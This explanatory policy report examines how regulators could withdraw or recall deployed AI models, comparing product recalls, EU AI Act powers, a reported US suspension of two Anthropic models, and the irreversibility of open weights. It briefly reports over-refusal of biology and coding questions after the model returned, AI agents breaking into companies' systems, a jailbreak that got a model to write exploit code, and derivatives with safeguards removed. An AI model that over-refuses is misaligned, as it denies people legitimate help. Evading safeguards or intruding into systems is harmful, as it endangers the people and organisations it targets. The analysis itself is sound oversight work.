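# Withdrawing AI Models Already Deployed: Evidence from Chemical Phase-outs and Product Recalls

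## What it means to recall, withdraw or phase out a product, and how AI models are distributed

Governments regularly take unsafe products off the market, from cars with faulty airbags to chemicals that build up in the body. An artificial intelligence (AI) model, the trained program behind a chatbot or an image generator, may also prove dangerous after millions of people have started using it. In the European Union, regulators already have the legal power to ask a company to withdraw or recall such a model. Whether the company could do so depends mostly on who holds copies of it.

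Some AI models run only on computers the developer controls, so the developer can shut them off. Others are files that anyone can download and keep. Regulators have little experience of recalling either kind, so much of the evidence has to come from the measured results of product recalls, what happened to chemicals after they were banned, and laws on goods that people already own. The biggest difference between these cases and AI models is probably that a person can copy a model file at almost no cost.

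### Four ways to act on a product already in use

A withdrawal stops further supply of a product but does not retrieve units already sold. For example, a shop chain withdraws a kettle with bad wiring by taking it off the shelves and sending unsold stock back to the factory, while households that have already bought the kettle keep it.

The purpose of a recall is to get those units returned, repaired, disabled or destroyed. A carmaker that writes to owners and replaces a defective airbag at the dealership is carrying out a recall, even though the owners keep their cars.

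A phase-out ends the production or use of something in stages, with deadlines. The US government lowered the permitted lead content of petrol in steps from the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Phase-outs often include derogations, which are exceptions for a named use. For example, leaded fuel for small piston-engined aircraft stayed legal.

A use restriction leaves the product on sale but limits who may use it or what it may be used for. American pesticide law reserves certain weedkillers and insecticides for certified applicators, so a trained farm worker may spray a product that a home gardener may not.

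Supply is the flow of new units to users, and stock is whatever remains in use or in the environment after that flow stops. Withdrawals and most phase-outs act on supply and leave the stock to wear out, which can take decades. A refrigerator built with a banned coolant, for example, keeps running until it breaks. Recalls act on the stock directly. A use restriction may reduce neither, since it changes only what people may lawfully do with the product.

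These terms need some care when applied to AI models, because the supply of a downloadable model may continue after the original supplier stops. Anyone who has the files can make a perfect copy for someone else, so the number of copies can grow, whereas the stock of a product such as a kettle can only shrink once the factory closes.

Recalls also depend on finding the product's owners. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission judges a recall by results that include reducing the hazard, notifying consumers and encouraging them to act (*Recall Effectiveness* page). EU law makes owners easier to find by requiring manufacturers to put a type, batch or serial number on each product, along with their name and address. Even so, many owners never respond. Regulators track this with the completion rate, the share of recalled units that owners returned or that companies repaired, replaced or refunded.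 A model file has no serial number to tell one copy from another, because all faithful copies are identical.

### The European definitions, and the gap between systems and models

The passage on serial numbers comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which covers most consumer goods. The regulation defines a recall as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have, and a withdrawal as any measure to keep a product still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

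The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, defines withdrawal and recall in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*. The definition of withdrawal is nearly word for word the one used for products, with "AI system" in place of "product". The definition of recall is broader, covering both the return of the system to its provider and "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers have received. A company can therefore recall an AI system without getting anything back, if it can make the system stop working.

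Both definitions describe a recall by its aim and set no level of success, so a recall that recovers almost nothing is still a recall in law. The AI Act's definition refers to systems made available to deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Read literally, it leaves out a hobbyist who runs a system at home, whereas the consumer-goods definition is meant to cover such people.

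The AI Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, and a model is not a system. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission explains that models are components of systems and become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the language model inside it is a model. Yet *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that providers of general-purpose models "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Article 93 does not define these terms. A 2026 amendment added new terms for smaller companies to *Article 3* but did not change the wording on recall and withdrawal.

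Withdrawal applies to models fairly easily. The Act's definition of making something available on the market expressly includes general-purpose models, and it covers free supply if that supply is part of a commercial activity. A company that offers a free download can therefore count as a supplier, and a regulator could ask it to stop. Recall is harder to apply, because "disabling the use" of a model is a much less clear instruction when the model is a file on thousands of strangers' computers than when one company runs it.

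### Who holds the model, who knows the users, who can switch it off

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers of leading models spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model. A model in public use is in one or more of three situations.

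In the simplest form of distribution, the developer runs the model on its own computers. A person types into an app, or a business's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another), and the developer's computers return the answer. The developer holds the copies of the weights and controls the customer accounts, so it can end access for one customer or for all of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer can therefore update safety filters, watch for patterns of misuse, revoke access or shut the system down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports one such shutdown, in which the company disabled two models for all customers.

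For a model in this situation, withdrawal and recall are almost the same, because users hold nothing that needs to be returned and cutting off access ends both supply and use. Theft is the exception, since stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

Many businesses reach a developer's model through another company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, runs a service called Bedrock that offers models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and others. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates, so both companies hold copies. AWS's *Data protection* page states that developers have no access to those accounts, to the usage logs or to what customers type. Amazon therefore knows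 more about the model's users than the developer does.

The developer has some information about who uses its model. According to AWS's *Request access to models* guide, Anthropic requires many first-time customers to submit a form with their company's name, website and intended use, although customers who use one of Bedrock's connection points can skip it. A developer can also attach conditions to the use of its model. According to AWS's *Data retention* documentation, customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 must let Amazon keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days and review them. Amazon reviews this content itself and does not share it with Anthropic.

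Responsibility for switching the model off is divided in the same way. Amazon has to act because it operates the accounts, and the developer's power to make it do so comes from their contract. A regulator who wanted such a model withdrawn would do well to address both companies. That is more work than sending one order, but it is feasible because there are few hosts and the developer knows who they are.

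The remaining case is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, copy and run. Developers usually publish through a distribution hub, a website that stores the files. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts more than 2 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Copies end up on laptops, university clusters and company servers in many countries, and nobody has a full list of who holds them.

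A developer can learn little from the hub's records about who has downloaded a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the company counts downloads on its servers, from requests for particular files, and collects no information from the user to do so. The totals are not deduplicated by user, according to its *Publisher Analytics* page, so one person who downloads a model ten times may look like ten people. Organisations that pay for detailed logs can see the country and region behind each request, but instead of the user's identity they get a hash, a scrambled code that nobody can turn back into a name or an internet address.

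Hugging Face's *Gated models* page describes a setting, off by default, that requires users to share a username and email address before they download a model and lets the developer block any of them later. A developer who turns it on gets a list similar to a carmaker's record of first buyers, which is useful for sending a warning but doesn't include anyone who received the files second-hand. Blocking a user prevents further downloads from the model's page but doesn't affect the copy already on the user's disk.

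Each holder of an open-weight model can delete their own copy, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to roll back every existing copy of published weights. It adds that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anybody install it. In this respect, an open-weight model is more like a printed book than a modern phone or car, which the manufacturer can update over the air.

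The situations overlap. Amazon's Bedrock offers models from DeepSeek and Meta, both of which publish weights. An order to Amazon could stop it from serving an open-weight model, but every downloaded copy would keep running.

### Derivative models, and what removal from a hub does

People who hold copies of open weights also modify them to make derivative models. They may train a model further on new examples (fine-tuning), merge its weights with another model's, or compress them, for example by storing the numbers less precisely (quantization). Some developers publish only an adapter, a small file that changes a base model's behaviour and needs the base model to run.

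Models derived from another model can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, finds 146 descendants of one IBM language model. Eighteen came directly from IBM's original, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and the other 128 descend from those 18. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

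The most popular model families have far more derivatives. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had more than 300,000. Hugging Face's count, which Constellation Research quotes from an August 2026 report, is 151,448 on its hub, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba's figure is for the whole Qwen "ecosystem" and may include models hosted elsewhere. Even the lower figure is a great many models for a regulator to assess, and it excludes unpublished derivatives.

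Removing a model from a hub stops new downloads from that hub but doesn't affect existing copies, which can run on their holders' computers without contacting it. Fine-tuned and quantized derivatives also remain usable, since each contains a full set of weights. Adapters are a partial exception because they need the base model to work, and anyone who doesn't already have it must get it elsewhere.

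By the time a developer removes a model, someone has often already posted a copy elsewhere. In September 2025, Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, a text-to-speech program, after finding that people had used it in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose (Microsoft, 2025). The company also took down a larger version of the model, according to the *vibevoice-models* page on Hugging Face, but a member of the public had uploaded a full copy the day before.

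### Where the positions part

Few people dispute these mechanics. The disagreement is over what a regulator can still achieve, and it comes down to four questions.

Withdrawing an AI model depends partly on whether anyone can reach the copies. Developers and hosts can reach the ones they run, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models with published weights spread across borders and are hard for any single developer to control.

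Another question is whether anyone can cut off the supply. Hubs can delete files, but anyone with a copy can upload them again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes removal as a significant barrier to casual misusers, so how much a partial cut helps is open to debate.

Whether the remaining copies of a withdrawn model matter depends partly on why the model is dangerous. An old model keeps working as it did at release, while newer models overtake it. The danger may shrink over time if it comes from the model being ahead of everyone's defences, but will not if it comes from an ability that stays harmful however old the model is. In that case, people can also keep building derivatives of it.

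Finally, the law may not cover models that have already been released. Legislators often exempt products already on the market from a new rule, either entirely or for a period, a practice known as grandfathering. The AI Act does not automatically apply to every system that was on the market before its rules took effect. A regulator could therefore lack the authority to order a model switched off, even with a cooperative developer, a short list of hosts and a working off switch.

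## The case that a model run by its developer can be withdrawn by order

Withdrawal looks easiest when a model runs on computers that its developer controls or contracts for. Shutting the model down on those computers stops it for every user at once, and nobody has to trace owners or persuade them to respond to a recall. Over-the-air car repairs are similar, except that the owner keeps the car.

Officials can also check that a company has switched off a model by trying to use it. If the order turns out to be a mistake, the company can turn the model back on, for everyone or for selected customers, whereas a crushed car can't be restored. On this view, a regulator needs only a lawful order and an identifiable developer who obeys it. The US government tested this idea in June 2026 on two of the most capable AI models then available.

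### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

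On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that it had found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration, and that officials spent hours early on Friday trying, without success, to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat. A formal letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

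The letter placed both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use them, whether abroad, living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

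The worldwide shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the letter, for a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Few recalls can have been faster. The shutdown required a legal order, since informal requests earlier that day had achieved nothing.

Conditions for the withdrawal were unusually favourable, though. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers can have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for two years would be much harder.

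### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version of events on X. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. A trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks presented export controls as a reluctant last resort. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. On that reasoning, even a brief withdrawal can be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare.

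Anthropic disputes both the alleged danger and the claim that it refused to fix it. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5.

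The published evidence favours Anthropic on this point, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has released no technical findings. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

If weaker models could do the same thing, switching off Fable 5 removed a product from the market without removing the ability that worried officials. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether other models had similar capabilities, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted. A regulator who can switch off one model still has to consider what its users, including those who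 misuse it, will use instead.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Export controls fit a model's weights well, but Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers.

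Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it is difficult to treat access to the model as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who prompts Fable 5 sees only its answer, not the weights or source code. The department has long treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the rules generally do not count potential access to a technology as a release.

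No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next developer to receive such a letter could challenge it with some hope of winning, so a regulator should not assume that every company will comply before contesting it.

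### How the models came back, and what the shutdown cost

Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed a list of named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

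By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This finding is slightly odd, because the weakness of the old safeguards had supposedly justified a worldwide shutdown.

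Anthropic also promised the government early access to powerful new models and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. A scale like this could have narrowed the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed on the first of these points.

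The company changed the model's safeguards and then restored users' access, much as a manufacturer recalls a product, repairs it and returns it to its owners.

Customers bore some of the losses. In *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Thubron reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. As a litigant, Legion had reason to emphasize its losses, and it had used the model for three days at most. But businesses do sometimes rebuild a product around a new model very quickly.

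Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models and to reroute or disable it. It also told them to check whether any other provider was still sending requests to the suspended models, since access to a served model may have to be shut off in more than one place.

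Contracts offered customers little help. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, points out that 18 days was too long for the credit suppliers usually give for short outages, but too short to let a customer end the contract. People who defend computer systems also lost a tool, and CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, argues that an order meant to stop hackers ended up hurting defenders.

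Some of the disruption to users continued after the shutdown ended. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that days after Fable 5 returned, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would fall back to the older model and promised to refine the filter.

### The European route

The European Union wrote its enforcement power into law before it needed to use it. The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, though developers have longer to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement, roughly starting with talks and moving up to orders.

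The first step is usually informal. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and the company discuss whether the company meets the rules. If those fail, the office can demand information and documents.

Officials can then evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets them demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. They can also require the developer to switch off any logging of their activity, which stops the company from studying the test while it is under way.

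The next measures are those in Article 93 of the AI Act, which go as far as withdrawal and recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. The European Commission's current text sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this sets a looser test for the harsher measures, although general principles of EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately.

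Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company's model poses systemic risk, it can offer commitments during the dialogue, such as new safeguards. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the US government reached a similar bargain in June, but it ended in a letter rather than the formal decision that would conclude the European process.

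A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The maximum under Article 101 of the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets redacted, while outside lawyers and experts it has hired can see most of the file unredacted.

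These steps seem too slow to stop a dangerous model within hours, so the regulation includes a faster route. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that looks right on first examination) that the company has broken the Act. That requirement may matter a good deal, because a developer could follow every rule and still find that its model had a dangerous ability nobody had foreseen. It is unclear whether the fast route would cover that case.

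An EU order would be easier to apply selectively than the American one, because companies can usually estimate a user's location from the internet connection but cannot determine nationality that way. Some Europeans would disguise their location and keep using the model, but the developer would not need to switch it off in Brazil or Japan.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced the restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

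In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Lawyers already dispute how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). So the EU's procedure, though better designed, has no track record, while the improvised American one has worked once.

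### Whether anyone would dare use the switch

A developer's ability to turn off a model is of little use if too many people depend on the model. OpenAI met a mild form of this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people liked GPT-4o's warm manner, and users objected loudly. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use it through the API.

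OpenAI acted for commercial reasons and could reverse its decision, which a company under a legal order cannot do. But elected officials would hear the same complaints and could also change their minds. GPT-4o's users also protested even though it had obvious replacements. Retirement eventually became manageable probably because almost everyone had stopped using the model, and a regulator facing an urgent danger could not wait for that.

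A government can be one of the customers that depend on a model. In early 2026 Anthropic declined to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the department formalised the decision in March. The designation barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work, but Hegseth gave the department up to six months to move to other suppliers.

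The department gave itself half a year to stop using a supplier it regarded as a security risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked them in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. The litigation was still going on in mid-June, when Rozenshtein wrote about it.

The government allowed months to withdraw the model in the Pentagon dispute, which its own staff relied on, but only hours to withdraw Fable 5, which the public had used since Tuesday. It saw a different danger in each case, and the Pentagon dispute was about terms of use, so no one claimed that the model had to stop running that night. Even so, a regulator should expect withdrawal to take longer as the number of important users grows, however quickly the computers can stop.

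Some customers want AI systems that the developer cannot disable. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a memorandum, issued a week before the Fable 5 order, in which the president told national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they depend on. The government then made Anthropic disable systems that allied governments depended on, and some of those governments were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. If other large customers get the same protection in their contracts, an order to the developer will no longer withdraw a model it runs from every user.

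Customers can also protect themselves by moving to open-weight models, which no supplier can take away. adhix (2026) predicted in *The First Recall* that the June order would push businesses to these models for their most important work. Nobody has yet measured whether it did. If many customers move, each withdrawal order will shrink the share of the market that later orders can reach.

### What a fair shutdown order would look like

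Many critics of the June order accept that a government should be able to order a shutdown. Anthropic said so in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies should not decide alone which risks society bears, but objects that the government acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

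The most obvious complaint is that nobody outside the government saw its findings. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern, so the company had to guess what to fix. Publishing a working jailbreak would help the people the order was meant to stop, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public but not from the developer. Even the four members of Congress who demanded the evidence offered to hear it in a classified meeting.

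The order also set no standard for restoring access. Anthropic regained access to its models through 18 days of negotiation, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter of 30 June, which lifted the controls, contained no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or appeal. Negotiation did work in this case, and officials facing a new kind of risk may not know in advance what would reassure them. The lack of a standard is therefore understandable in a first case, but it would be hard to excuse after several such orders.

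Critics also say the order was far too broad, because it named foreigners but cut off everyone. Transformer suspects that officials intended this, and used export controls knowing that a total shutdown was the only way to comply. If so, the order was broad because officials used a law written for another purpose. The partial return of Mythos 5 shows that narrower orders are practical when a company deals with a known list of organisations, but not that a company could check hundreds of millions of individual users.

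adhix raises a subtler worry about incentives. Anthropic had said publicly that its most capable models could help attackers, and this candour gave the government grounds to treat them as dangerous. A less scrupulous company might conclude that it should disclose less. The administration's account offers a partial answer, because officials blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak report more than its published warnings. A better remedy is for governments to test models themselves before release, so that they do not depend on what a company chooses to admit.

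*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a process that would address most of these complaints. A new agency would test powerful models in the 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to confirm the problem, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days or the order would lapse.

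More serious dangers would bring stronger remedies. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, and a more serious one for limiting access to certain customers. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. Rasser answers the worry that industry would capture such an agency by noting that the June episode began with one company's private report to a cabinet member. Funding may be the bigger obstacle. He says the government's existing testing centre has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

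In July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Kessler seemed less keen on new rules, and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

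Speed and fairness conflict here, though less than they would for a physical product. A developer can restore a model it runs itself almost as quickly as it removed it, so a mistaken order means days of lost use. The law can therefore allow the shutdown first and require the government to provide proof soon afterwards, but only if the order expires when the government fails to do so. Without an expiry date, the company has to negotiate to get the order lifted, and a government that dislikes the company has little reason to hurry.

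Uncertainty has already spread beyond Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that in late June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the US government had approved. One successful shutdown seems to have made informal requests much harder to refuse.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

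An order to a developer affects only the copies that the developer or its hosts control. If someone has stolen the weights, the thief's copy keeps running. This is one reason a government might want to know how well a company guards its weights before relying on such an order.

A shutdown also cannot take back what the model has already produced. Someone who used Fable 5 on 11 June to find a flaw in a bank's software still knew about the flaw on 13 June. The bank has to repair its software to fix this kind of harm, because switching off the model only stops people from using it to find more flaws.

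After a model is withdrawn, the hardest thing to recover may be another model that has copied its abilities. A developer can make such a copy by distillation, which means sending the original model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its models. Fear of such copying may have contributed to the June order, since Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported worries that China could copy Mythos, though it was unclear who had gained access or how.

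Cutting off access to a model stops anyone from collecting more of its answers, so an early shutdown leaves someone training a copy with less data than a late one. But that person keeps the answers already collected and any model trained on them, and may be in a country where the order has no force. If they then publish the copy's weights, anyone can download a model with the ability that the regulator wanted off the market.

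## The case that released weights cannot be recalled and must be controlled before release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Many researchers and officials conclude that governments should act while the developer still holds the only copies.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. For a model that is good at hacking, the institute writes, this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

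Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the same month that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy in Europe, the United States, China and the UK, agrees. Some committed supporters of open weights also agree. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, argues for publishing weights by default but calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

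These people disagree about what governments should do. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he wants mandatory tests for the most capable models before release. The Drupal founder would let a government block publication only in exceptional cases.

NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, warned in its 2024 *Recommendations* that restrictions work best if imposed before a capability appears in an open-weight model, because removing the capability afterwards may be impossible. However, it found too little evidence to restrict open weights at that time.

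### Why a published model stays published

The argument has four premises. Copies of weights are exact and cost almost nothing to make. The developer doesn't know everyone who has a copy. Models derived from the weights have the same abilities under other names. Any surviving copy can be used to make more. If all four are true, a regulator who wants to control a model has to do so before its weights are released.

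Even very large models are easy to copy. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A copy that works exactly as well as Moonshot's own fits on a single hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

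The number of copies in circulation is unknown but certainly large. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face had counted 2,045 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 by mid-August. That is more than three times the combined total for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), according to Hugging Face figures reported by Fortune. Alibaba claims over 3 billion downloads for Qwen, a figure that includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

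Download counts overstate the number of holders, but even if only one Qwen download in 10,000 left a lasting copy, there would still be about 200,000 copies, spread across more than 460 models. Download counts also miss some copies, such as those a company makes inside its own network. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* notes that they do not capture private deployments.

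Most holders can also legally pass the files on. eWeek reports that Hugging Face tracked 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in 2026. Of these, 59% used the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% the MIT licence, both of which let anyone copy and redistribute the work. People who shared a model under these terms had no reason to keep a record of it.

Hugging Face counts more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models, so one family's abilities can be available under many different names. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute base models, and who now influence much of what ordinary users can run. Some remove the safeguards on purpose, and CFG, a European think tank, reports thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on the hub. A regulator who had the original model deleted by name would still have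 to find all of these derivatives.

One remaining copy is enough for someone to upload the model again, perhaps in a country where the regulator has no authority. In early 2025, Italy restricted the served version of DeepSeek's model by banning the app. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the ban came within 72 hours but the weights remained free to download.

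The argument is weaker for people who have a copy of the weights but cannot run them. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for serving it to users. Hardly anyone has that hardware at home, so most people who want to use Kimi K3 must go through a hosting company, which a regulator can find.

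This barrier seems to fall fairly quickly, however. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year or less. Home computers can then run newer, smaller models with similar ability, even if the original model stays too large for them. For the first year or so, a regulator may therefore have more control over casual use of a very large model than the argument suggests, but not over use by a well-funded group that can rent the hardware.

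### What governments could do before publication

Testing before release is the most widely discussed tool. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the release.

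Amodei also wants governments to be able to reverse a release, which would work for models hosted by their developers but not for published weights. In his July statement, he says the same tests should apply to open and closed models, but that less capable ones, such as those from universities and start-ups, should be exempt.

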